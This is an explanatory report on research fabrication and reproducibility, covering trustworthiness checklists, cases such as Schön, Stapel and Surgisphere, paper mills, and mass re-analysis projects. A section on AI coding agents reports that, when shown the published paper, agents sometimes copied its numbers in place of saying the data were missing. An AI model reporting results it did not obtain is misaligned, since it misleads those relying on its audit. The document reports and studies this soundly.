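*Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) examined which extra checks reviewers could realistically make. Assessors tried 72 checks on trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. Many of the checks were hard to understand or apply, which may have made some assessors too suspicious. The assessors' judgements had no clear relationship with the standard ratings of bias, so those ratings cannot replace a separate check of whether a trial is trustworthy.

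After a further round of expert consultation, Wilkinson and colleagues released a shorter checklist, *INSPECT-SR*, as a preprint in September 2025. It has 21 items in four groups, according to bayesma's *INSPECT-SR*, a guide to software that implements the checklist. One group covers events since publication, such as a retraction.

The reviewers judge whether they have serious concerns about a trial, without having to prove misconduct or decide between fraud and honest error. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* says the developers had submitted the checklist to Cochrane for formal endorsement and expect it to become the standard.

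The checklist suits reviewers because it lets them exclude a trial they do not trust without accusing anyone. It does not give them the patient-level data, so a carefully invented trial may still pass. An excluded trial also stays in the journal, where doctors and other reviewers can keep using it unless someone investigates.

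## Fabricated research that passed review

A journal that suspects fabrication usually has to ask the authors' employer to investigate, because the employer controls the laboratory, the computers and the records. Most of what is known about how invented results got past referees, and what exposed them, comes from these investigations and from outside critics.

The table covers seven well-known cases. Referees approved the first six for publication, mostly in leading journals. The last is a preprint, a paper its author posted online before review. The final column shows the time from publication to the retraction or the first official finding. Fabrication has not been proven in every case. Sylvain Lesné disputes the retraction of his paper, and independent reviewers never received the Surgisphere database they tried to inspect.

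| Case | Where it appeared | What the manuscript showed | Who noticed | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Hendrik Schön, physics | *Nature*, *Science* and other journals, up to 2002 | Curves of electrical measurements | Physicists inside and outside his laboratory | The numbers behind the curves, left in electronic drafts | About 2 years |
| Hwang Woo-suk, stem cells | *Science*, 2004 and 2005 | Photographs of cells and DNA profiles | A former member of his team, then scientists online | DNA tests on the remaining cells | 22 months and 6 months |
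| Diederik Stapel, psychology | Many journals, up to 2011 | Averages and statistical tests | Three junior colleagues | His datasets and his confession | 7 years from the first confirmed fraud |
| Michael LaCour, political science | *Science*, 2014 | Changes in survey answers | Graduate students planning a similar study | A survey firm's denial, and data that matched an older survey | 5 months |
| Surgisphere, Covid-19 drugs | *The Lancet* and *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020 | Summary tables from a hospital database | Outside clinicians and statisticians | The company's refusal to release the data | 13 days for the *Lancet* paper |
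| Sylvain Lesné, Alzheimer's disease | *Nature*, 2006 | Images of protein bands | Anonymous commenters and a neuroscientist | Signs of copying and splicing, with no records to verify the images | 18 years |
| Aidan Toner-Rodgers, economics of AI | Preprint, 2024 | Statistics on AI use in a materials laboratory | A computer scientist | A confidential review by his university, MIT | 6 months |

### Schön's curves

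Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön and his colleagues at Bell Labs in the United States began to report that they had made organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the results. The work depended on a thin insulating layer that had to withstand a very strong electric field, perhaps 80 megavolts per centimetre. A team at Los Alamos trying to copy the method reached about 15. But nobody could tell whether Schön's results were false or he was better at making the layers, especially as the machine he used to make them was in his old laboratory in Germany.

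Bell Labs appointed five physicists and engineers to investigate Jan Hendrik Schön's work. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) found that Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone. The papers under suspicion had 20 co-authors, but none had witnessed any of the most important results, so they could not have told reviewers that the results were fabricated.

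Managers at Bell Labs heard about problems in the autumn of 2001 but put them down to poor record-keeping. The following spring, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers looked alike, although they supposedly showed different experiments. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that the first matches were between two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Salon (2002) reported during the investigation that Schön had blamed a clerical error and offered replacement figures.

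The committee had very little to check because Schön had deleted almost all of his raw data, which he said was because his computer was short of space. The devices had broken or been thrown away, and the machine in Germany no longer produced such good layers. But some early drafts of the papers still contained the numbers he had used to plot the figures. One figure showed the electrical resistance of a plastic at several densities of charge. When the committee divided one of its curves by 3.96, the result matched another curve at every point but one. Real measurements contain random noise, so two separate runs would not match this closely even if the same physical law governed both.

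The committee also found results so precise that they would have required 5,000 measurements, and a curve that came partly from a formula. Schön admitted the substitution and said he thought a smoother curve would look better. In September 2002, after four months of work, the committee reported misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it had examined. Bell Labs fired him at once. He still maintained that he had seen the effects, and without data or devices the committee could not say whether they were real.

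Physics Today asked Donald Levy, the editor of a chemistry journal, whether the referees should have caught the fraud. He said no, because they have to assume that authors are honest. This is a good defence of the referees, but the journals could have done more. If they had required every author to submit the plotted numbers, a referee could have found the duplicated curve by dividing one column by another, without first suspecting anyone.

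### Stapel's datasets

Schön kept his colleagues away from the experiments. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, handed his colleagues invented data to work with, which gave them a better chance of noticing the fabrication.

Three universities where Diederik Stapel had worked set up committees to investigate him. Their joint report, the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), describes the warnings about his data. Three young researchers had told faculty managers about irregularities in datasets he supplied, and two professors had noticed that some of his data were too good to be true. None of this led to action. Later, three other young researchers watched him for months until they had enough details to show that something was wrong. In late August 2011 they went to their head of department, who told the university's rector,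 and Stapel lost his job within weeks.

The committees then examined everything Stapel had published since 1994, with the help of statisticians. They asked him to list the papers that used invented data and asked his co-authors for datasets, questionnaires and emails. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports that they established fraud in 55 publications and found indications of it in 11 older ones. Univers' *Levelt* (2012) dates the first confirmed fraud to 2004 and the earliest strong suspicions to 1996. Fraud from his years in Amsterdam was harder to confirm because the underlying material no longer existed, so the gap between those dates may not mean that he was more honest in the 1990s.

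Such thorough investigations are rare. The committees believed that nobody had examined a fraudster's entire output before, and described the work as slow and expensive. Most investigators look only at papers that somebody has complained about, or at a small sample. If the Dutch universities had done that, many of the 55 papers would probably still be in good standing.

Levelt and the other two chairs pointed out in a letter to *The Psychologist* that Stapel's 137 publications had involved 70 co-authors and many referees, mostly at leading journals, and that 18 committees had examined his students' dissertations. They said that almost none of these people had noticed the oddities, and that the journals' referees shared the blame.

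Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece, objects that this is hindsight. The referees were reading plausible findings by a star with a spotless reputation, while the committees already knew that much of his work was fraudulent. The objection is fair for the invented data, but weaker against the committees' other complaint, that many of the papers had obvious methodological faults that a referee could have criticised without suspecting fraud. However, referees in the planted-error trials missed about two thirds of the serious errors, so Stapel's referees may have been no worse than usual.

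### Why people believed the results

In all six published cases, the referees apparently accepted the data without checking them, and so did readers who had more time. In an editorial printed alongside the Surgisphere paper in *The Lancet*, Christian Funck-Brentano, a professor of clinical pharmacology, and a colleague repeated the paper's warning that hydroxychloroquine could harm the heart. The journal later had to retract and replace the editorial too, according to Retraction Watch's *A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial* (2020). Toner-Rodgers's preprint claimed that AI tools had greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", as Futurism reports, and the European Central Bank cited it.

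Many of these failures occurred because referees did not see the raw data. In the Surgisphere case, even some of the authors had not seen it. Mandeep Mehra, who led the *Lancet* study, apologised for not doing enough to check that the data source was suitable. Lesné's paper is an exception, because the suspicious features were in the published images, and a careful enough referee might have noticed them in 2006.

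Many people hoped these invented results were true, but only some of the results matched what a field already expected. Such a match is often given as the reason fabrication succeeds. Lesné's paper identified a particular form of amyloid, a protein that many researchers already believed was a cause of Alzheimer's disease. Stapel's effects seemed plausible to other psychologists. But Hwang claimed to have derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, which would have been a historic achievement, and the Bell Labs committee listed results that contradicted known physics among its grounds for suspecting Schön.

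Reporting results that people hoped for may not distinguish fabricated papers from honest ones. *Nature* and *Science* choose papers partly because the results are exciting, so the honest papers they print also tend to report results people hoped for. Researchers would have to compare fabricated and honest papers from the same journals to find out whether they differ in this respect.

### How the frauds came to light

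Hwang's case and Stapel's both began with insiders. A former member of Hwang's team contacted a Korean television programme, and researchers online then spotted duplicated photographs. Seoul National University found that only two of the 11 cell lines in the 2005 paper existed, and that both came from ordinary fertilised eggs (Parry, 2006, *Korean cloning studies were fakes*). It also found that the DNA of the surviving cells from the 2004 paper did not match the supposed donor's. Doubts had become public in November 2005, and the university issued its final findings in January. It could settle the matter so quickly because some of the cells were still available to test.

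LaCour's fraud came to light because others wanted to build on his work. He reported that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change a voter's mind about same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman, a graduate student at Berkeley, planned a similar study and asked polling firms what it would cost. Most said they could not do it, let alone on a student's budget. LaCour had claimed $793,000 in research grants, but *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he later admitted there were none.

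When Broockman and his colleague Joshua Kalla contacted the survey firm that LaCour said he had used, they learned that it had never heard of the project. They then examined the dataset he had posted with his paper. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) showed that the voters' initial answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey. The changes over time were unusually small and looked like perfect random noise. According to Discover's *The problem with Michael LaCour's rebuttal*, these findings imply that he had taken answers from the older survey at random.

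Broockman and Kalla later ran a real canvassing experiment, and the National Association of Science Writers (NASW, 2016) said the result appeared to vindicate the method. A successful replication would therefore not have exposed LaCour, and might have made people trust his paper more. Failed replications didn't expose Schön either, though they made physicists impatient with his claims.

Outsiders exposed the other three cases, at very different speeds. The Surgisphere paper, published on 22 May 2020, described more than 96,000 Covid-19 patients. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of hydroxychloroquine. By 28 May, over 200 clinicians, statisticians and other researchers had signed an open letter asking where the data came from, according to MORU, a tropical medicine institute whose staff helped organise the letter. Three of the paper's four authors then asked for an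 independent review. Healio's *Lancet retracts controversial hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study* (2020) explains that Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or its audit report, so the three withdrew the paper on 4 June.

Important papers are not always checked quickly. Lesné's 2006 paper had about 2,500 citations and stood for 18 years before it was retracted. Anonymous PubPeer users first questioned the images in another of his papers in late 2021, which led the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag to the 2006 paper. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that Schrag alerted the journals, the university and the US National Institutes of Health in early 2022. *Nature*'s *Retraction Note* (2024) lists signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Six of Lesné's co-authors agreed to the retraction,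 but Lesné did not.

People can cite a paper without checking its result or relying on it. Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo* quotes Alzheimer's researchers who say the paper was never central to amyloid research. One of them is Karen Ashe, the paper's senior author, who has an interest in that view. If they are right, this may help explain why the paper survived for so long, since fewer laboratories would have needed its result to hold up in their own work.

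The public does not know what was wrong with the Toner-Rodgers paper. A computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about it to Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, in January 2025, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that a confidential review had found reason to withdraw the paper, but it gave no further details, citing student privacy. Readers can rely on MIT's verdict but cannot check it, and critics of other papers cannot learn much from it.

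These cases are a poor guide to fabrication in general, because only exposed frauds can appear in the table. An invented result in an obscure paper that nobody tries to build on could easily escape detection by any of the routes above. Most of the trials with false data that Carlisle found at *Anaesthesia* had unremarkable results, so the typical fabricated paper may be much duller than these. The table also leaves out any fraud that referees stopped, so it can't be used to estimate how often they succeed.

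### How common fabrication is

Formal complaints suggest that fabrication is rare. In 2002 the *Physical Review* journals were receiving 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year, and almost none concerned invented data. Their editor-in-chief, Martin Blume, added that he didn't know what the journals were failing to catch.

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. When surveys asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents said they knew of someone who had falsified results. These figures are compatible because one offender can have many colleagues. Some people may have confessed to something harmless, since "modified" could include removing a faulty reading for good reasons. But people who have committed fraud have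 an obvious reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey.

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, tried to make confession safer. They asked researchers in every field in the Netherlands about the previous three years, and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified them. For these questions they used randomised response, a technique that hides what any one person has done. In a common version, each respondent privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. But if π is the true share of offenders, the expected share of "yes" answers is

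λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π

so the researchers can work backwards from λ to π. If 19.5% of people answer "yes", the estimate is about 4%.

This protects respondents, but careless answers can distort the estimate. Suppose nobody has fabricated anything and 90% of people follow the instructions, while 10% answer "yes" or "no" at random. The share of "yes" answers is then 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 20%, which the formula converts to a fabrication rate of 5%. So the higher Dutch figure could come from more people confessing honestly or from people rushing through the questions. The response rate was also low, at about a fifth where the researchers could calculate it, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in research integrity.

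None of these surveys measures the share of papers that contain invented data. A researcher who fabricated one result in three years may have published a dozen honest papers in that time, while Stapel invented data for dozens of papers. The surveys mainly show that fabrication is probably far more common than formal accusations suggest.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also found that researchers who thought referees were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to report committing it, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Referees may deter some fraud even though they rarely catch it. The survey cannot establish whether the belief or the misconduct came first, however, so the association could also arise because people who have already got away with fabrication have good reason to think that referees won't notice.

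### Paper mills

Paper mills serve customers who usually just need a publication for a degree, a job or a promotion, whereas Schön, Stapel and LaCour wanted credit for important discoveries. The mills mass-produce manuscripts, often with invented data or recycled images, and sell places on the author list. Brokers then arrange publication in particular journals. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) explains that some editors collude with authors to publish problematic papers in bulk, so some mills don't have to deceive the journal.

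In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for editors who might be helping paper mills at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. They found that 0.25% of the journal's editors had handled 30.2% of the papers it later retracted, but only 1.3% of all its papers. This concentration is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't prove that each of those editors took part knowingly. A paper mill might keep going back to an editor who never looked closely.

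The largest known mass retraction was at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021. Many of its journals ran special issues, which are collections of papers overseen by a guest editor from outside the journal. A paper mill that controlled or fooled the guest editor could get a batch of papers through review. *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (Van Noorden, 2023) reports that over 8,000 of that year's retractions came from Hindawi, most of them from special issues. The company's editors had become suspicious, and outside critics had pointed to incoherent text and irrelevant references.

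Hindawi generally retracted these papers because somebody had manipulated the review process, which is easier to establish than fabrication, so it could act on thousands of papers without a committee like Bell Labs's investigating each one. But the 8,000 retractions don't show how many studies were invented, and some honest authors may have lost papers because they submitted them to a corrupt special issue.

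The methods that exposed the individual frauds work badly against paper mills. Buyers and sellers both profit, so neither has much reason to talk, and few scientists try to build on a dull paper in a minor journal. But a mill that produces papers cheaply tends to repeat itself. Richardson and colleagues traced networks of papers that shared duplicated images, and tortured phrases can also link papers by seemingly unconnected authors. A referee who sees only one of the papers cannot notice the repetition.

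Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years (about 5%). If both rates continued, the share of papers suspected of coming from mills would double every 1.7 years, and a share of 1% would reach 10% in about five and a half years. Both rates can't continue for long, because the share would soon pass 100%.

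The estimate also depends on how critics search for fraud. They have developed better software and checked more papers in recent years, which would make suspected fraud grow even if real fraud did not. But many recent mill papers have yet to attract suspicion, and papers from mills that stop reusing images and phrases may never attract it. The true growth rate could therefore be lower or higher than the estimate. The gap between 1.5 and 15 years is so wide that mills are probably growing faster than honest research even if the estimate is well off. EASE's *Fraudulent publication growth is outpacing legitimate science* (2025), a summary for science editors, adds that publishers' measures against organised fraud are tiny compared with the problem.

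## Re-running the analysis

A reader who has a paper's data and code can re-run the analysis and check whether it gives the published numbers. This can expose mistakes that no referee could have seen in the manuscript. Changing parts of the analysis can also show how much the result depends on the authors' choices.

Suppose an economist wants to check a paper that reports that a training scheme raised wages by 6%. She downloads the replication package, a folder with the authors' data, code and instructions, then runs the code and compares its output with the tables in the paper. If the numbers match, she tries reasonable alternatives to the paper's choices one at a time, such as leaving out people with extreme wages, and sees whether the effect remains. With three ways to treat extreme wages, two measures of pay and four sets of background variables, she could also run all 24 combinations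 (3 × 2 × 4), which is called a "multiverse analysis".

### Getting the data and code

Most attempts to re-run an analysis would end at the first step, getting the data. For SCORE, Olivia Miske and 127 colleagues examined 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that only 24% of the papers had data available, and 20% had both data and code.

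Journals can change this by requiring authors to share their data and code. The proportion of SCORE's journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. *Nature*'s *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) tracked 12 leading journals in those fields and found that 59% of their papers had a replication package in 2014 and close to 90% did by 2021. Where a journal appointed a data editor to enforce its policy, much of the improvement came within a year.

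However, sharing policies do little for papers published before they took effect. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) describes a search for replication packages from *Management Science* and *Marketing Science* that found none for most articles predating the journals' policies.

A package may also leave out the raw data and the code that cleaned them. Only about 30% of the economics and political science papers came with both. Without them, nobody can see whether the authors dropped the wrong people or merged two files incorrectly before the main analysis.

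Even complete code often fails at first because it refers to a folder on the author's own computer or needs software that has since changed. These faults are trivial but take time to fix. The teams that checked the economics and political science papers spent an average of 13 working days on each, including time on alternative analyses. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few papers must have taken far longer than most.

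### How often the published numbers come back

Miske's team could try to reproduce the results of 143 papers, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 54% of these and at least approximately for 74%. The exact matches amount to about 77 papers, or 13% of the original 600. Most of the others were not checked, so they have not been shown to be wrong.

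The success rate depended heavily on what the authors had shared. When the team had both data and code, they reproduced 77% of papers exactly and 91% at least approximately. They reproduced only about 11% exactly when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original source, for example by downloading census records and preparing them as the paper described.

Authors who share are not necessarily seven times as accurate. Rebuilding a dataset is a much harder test, because the analyst has to guess at every step the paper leaves out, and a wrong guess looks just like an error by the authors. Careful authors may also be more willing to share. The 23% of papers whose results did not match exactly even with data and code are more worrying, since there was much less left to guess. Differences between computer systems may explain some of these.

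### Mass reproduction in economics and political science

The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to re-analyse published work, ran the project on economics and political science. It covered 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. Many of the teams took part in "replication games", one-day events for which groups of three to five people choose a recent paper from a shortlist.

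The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. This is probably close to the best rate currently achievable, because the journals enforce their policies and the sample favoured papers that use public data.

But a paper can pass this test even if its code contains a mistake, because re-running the code repeats the mistake. The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. In the worst cases, the authors had duplicated many observations or mislabelled who received the treatment. Some errors did not affect the conclusions, and the teams probably missed others. Rewriting the analysis in different software can reveal such errors. Teams did this 23 times and found major differences for three studies and minor ones for ten.

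The teams then tried other reasonable analyses. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The figure was 78% when teams changed how they measured the supposed cause, but only 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome.

The median re-analysed effect was 99% of the published size, so the other 28% were not necessarily false findings. Many results lost significance because they had only just reached it. Suppose an estimate is 2.1 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.036. If controlling for different background variables shrinks the estimate by 10%, the ratio falls to 1.89 and the p-value rises to 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

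This only partly excuses the original papers. Their results clustered just above the significance threshold, while those of the re-analyses did not, which suggests that authors or journals had favoured analyses that gave significant results.

The 72% also depends on who checked the papers. Teams with more coding experience found the results less robust, perhaps because they knew where to look. Their choice of papers doesn't seem to explain this, since experienced people were less likely to have chosen a paper out of doubt. If experienced teams had checked every paper, the figure would probably have been lower.

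Re-analysts make mistakes too, so the institute sends each report to the original authors before releasing it. About 95% of those it contacted responded, and around two thirds of the re-analysis teams said the exchange had improved their report. Some disagreement remained for only 23% of the papers.

### Giving the same data to many analysts

In the institute's project, one team usually decided which alternatives were reasonable for a paper. A many-analyst study instead gives the same data and question to several people who work separately, and compares their answers. Earlier studies of this kind usually used a single dataset, and their organisers may have chosen datasets that were likely to produce disagreement. SCORE's robustness study avoided this by drawing 100 studies from a broad sample of papers.

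In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), the organisers took one claim from each study and made sure it was worded as an idea, not a statistical result. They gave each claim, along with the original paper and data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst tested the claim in whatever way seemed best and reported a single main result.

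The analysts carried out 504 re-analyses. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of them, found no clear effect in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did for 80. If each re-analysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five analysts of a study would agree for only about 22 studies (0.74⁵). Some claims must therefore be much more robust to re-analysis than others, and a reader cannot tell which from the single analysis in the paper.

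The analysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Aczel and colleagues measured size with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations. Only 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 of the original estimate, and 57% came within 0.20. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those margins are three quarters of a point and three points.

Analysts who rated themselves more expert were no more likely to agree with the original study, and other researchers who assessed the quality of the analyses did not find that poor methods explained the differences. The type of study mattered more. All the analysts agreed with the original for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the studies that only observed people. Experimenters control more of the conditions, which leaves analysts fewer choices.

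Some of the spread arises because a claim stated in words can mean several things. In an earlier study, 46 teams analysed the same speech recordings, and whether researchers found evidence for a prediction could depend on how they chose to measure the speech signal. Teams that choose different measures may all be correct about slightly different questions. A paper can reduce this kind of disagreement by stating its claim more exactly.

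The margin of error in a paper normally covers only sampling error, the luck of who ended up in the study. If *s* is the standard deviation from sampling and *a* is the standard deviation between reasonable analysts, and the two are independent, the total for one randomly chosen analyst is

√(*s*² + *a*²)

If the variation between analysts is as large as the sampling error, the real margin of error is about 1.4 times the printed one, which covers only sampling error. Aczel and colleagues cite earlier many-analyst studies in which the variation between analysts appeared to be larger than the sampling error.

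Registering the analysis in advance stops authors from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering. It would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis, because another defensible plan might still have given a different answer. Flattering choices may explain why the median effect was 0.43 in the original papers and 0.35 in the re-analyses. The re-analysts may also have favored choices that gave a different answer from the original, because that is more interesting to report.

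The 74% may not hold for published research as a whole. The organisers left out studies whose data they could not get or whose original numbers they could not reproduce, and these may be less robust. The analysts had also read the original paper, which may have led some of them to choose similar methods. Treating their answers as votes would also be a mistake, because one of five analyses may be better than the other four.

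### What a matching result cannot show

Reproducing a result exactly shows that a paper describes its analysis accurately. Invented or biased data can still pass this test. For example, a survey that reached only satisfied customers will give the same misleading average every time someone recalculates it. A many-analyst study doesn't help if all the analysts start from the same bad data.

The Center for Open Science reports that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only modestly correlated in SCORE. A failure to reproduce a result does not prove that the finding is false, because the original analysis may have been poorly documented or the person checking it may have made a mistake.

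### AI agents that reproduce papers

Much of the work of re-running an analysis is installing software and repairing code, which AI systems can increasingly do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) tested two coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies have since released newer models.

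The agents received the data and code for 54 social science papers, with names and titles removed, and had to answer 221 questions about the results. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent answered all its questions correctly. Ten questions were impossible to answer because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to say so. The researchers repeated the test with the published paper included, and then with an added instruction to explore defensible alternatives and pick the results closest to the paper's.

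| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6: papers reproduced | Claude Opus 4.6: impossible questions recognised | GPT-5.3-Codex: papers reproduced | GPT-5.3-Codex: impossible questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 78.0% | 100% | 35.8% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 80.4% | 63.3% | 41.4% | 90.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to match the paper | 79.6% | 70.0% | 44.4% | 60.0% |

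The 78% is impressive because Claude had to fix broken code without help. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier test that covered several fields. But Alizadeh and colleagues had already run the code for all 54 papers and kept only results that came out the same three times. The figure therefore measures how well the agent works with usable material, and would be lower for a random sample of papers.

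The impossible questions matter most to anyone who wants to use an agent as an auditor. When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that the data were missing. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the instruction to match the paper. For Claude, however, including the paper alone did at least as much damage, and the instruction made no clear difference. There were only ten impossible questions, each asked three times, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

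One remedy is to hide the results from the agent. For each of 48 papers, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents the original data, a description of the methods and empty copies of the tables, but neither the paper nor its code. The agents had to write the analysis themselves. The Institute for Replication had already reproduced all 48 papers in full.

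The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and more than 80% of its estimates fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. The three agents that did best on direction matched the sign of the original estimate 85–91% of the time. Matching the sign is a lenient measure because a random guess would be right half the time. An agent that worked out 70% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 85%.

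Kohler and colleagues traced most of the errors to papers that did not describe their methods fully. An agent's failure for this reason is still useful, because it reveals a gap in the description that would also stop a human reader from repeating the analysis.

Agents could also make multiverse analyses much less work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that reproduced the main estimate of each of ten papers from a management journal and then varied the analysis. It warns against treating the output as an automatic verdict, because agents make mistakes and a result that changes under another analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

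Running the same agent twice may not give the same verdict. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026) reports twelve runs on four papers. The runs differed in how they divided a paper into claims, how closely their numbers matched and what evidence counted as a match. A journal that used agents for this would have to set those rules in advance. It would still need authors to share their data, since even a perfect agent could have started on only about a quarter of SCORE's 600 papers.

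## Repeating the study

To learn whether a result was due to chance, researchers have to run the study again with new participants, cells or animals. Even when studies are honest, competent and well refereed, a large share of their claims can be false because of chance.

### How honest research produces false claims

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A study's power is the chance that it gets a significant result when the effect is real. With 80% power, the researchers detect 80 of the 100 real effects. They also test 900 effects that don't exist, and at the usual 5% threshold about 45 of those tests come out significant by chance. That makes about 125 significant findings, of which about 64% are true. If the studies are small and have only 20% power, they detect 20 real effects and still produce about 45 false positives, so only about 31% of the significant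 findings are true.

In general, the share of significant findings that are true is

power × prior / (power × prior + *α*(1 − prior))

where the prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *α* is the significance threshold. This is the earlier formula for how often a flag is right, with power as the detection rate, *α* as the false-positive rate and the prior as the base rate.

Ioannidis (2005) made the argument famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. One of his examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the search finds six of the ten, along with about 5,000 that are unrelated to the disease.

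He also adds a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of results that should have been non-significant but that researchers present as findings because of how they designed, analysed or reported the study. In the formula, power becomes power + *u*(1 − power), and *α* becomes *α* + *u*(1 − *α*). The table gives the share of significant findings that are true.

| Hypotheses that are true | Power | No bias | *u* = 10% | *u* = 30% |
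|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 66% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 85% | 72% |

The formula is sound, but the claim in Ioannidis's title depends on the values entered, and nobody has measured the prior or the bias for most fields. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect but call his proof partly circular. If 10% of hypotheses are true and the bias, *u*, is 10%, a claim has only a 53% probability of being true even if the study is infinitely large and never errs by chance, so assuming that much bias more or less assumes the conclusion. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probabilities in his examples ranged from 0.1% for exploratory searches to 85% for large trials, and that even without bias most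 research outside large trials would probably fall below 50%.

The model also treats every effect as either real or absent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) revisits this simplification. Many real effects are smaller than their published estimates, which a count of true and false claims doesn't show.

### Selective publication and flexible analysis

Journals and authors prefer significant results, so many non-significant ones are never published. Researchers collected every claim they could find in 200 of SCORE's papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (90%) were significant. If the studies had 80% power, only 80% of their tests would be significant even if every hypothesis were true. Either their power was extraordinarily high or many non-significant results are missing.

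Selecting for significant results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a drug's true benefit equals the standard error of the trial that tests it, which gives the trial about 17% power. The estimate has to be almost twice the true benefit to reach significance. Trials that reach it overestimate the benefit by a factor of about 2.5 on average, and if only those are published, a reader who averages them will overestimate it by about as much.

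Flexible analysis also produces false findings. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers studying an effect that doesn't exist while taking some common liberties with their methods. With two outcome measures, they get a significant result 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. If they test 20 people per group and add ten more when the result isn't significant, the figure is 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to account for gender gives 11.7%, and running three conditions but reporting whichever comparison is significant gives 12.6%. Researchers who do all four get a significant result 61% of the time. If 10% of their hypotheses were true, only about 15% of their significant findings would be true, even if they never missed a real effect.

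To show how easy this is, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (*p* = .040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, but the participants were real and the statistical test was legitimate. A referee who saw just the final analysis could have objected only to the conclusion.

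### Designing a replication

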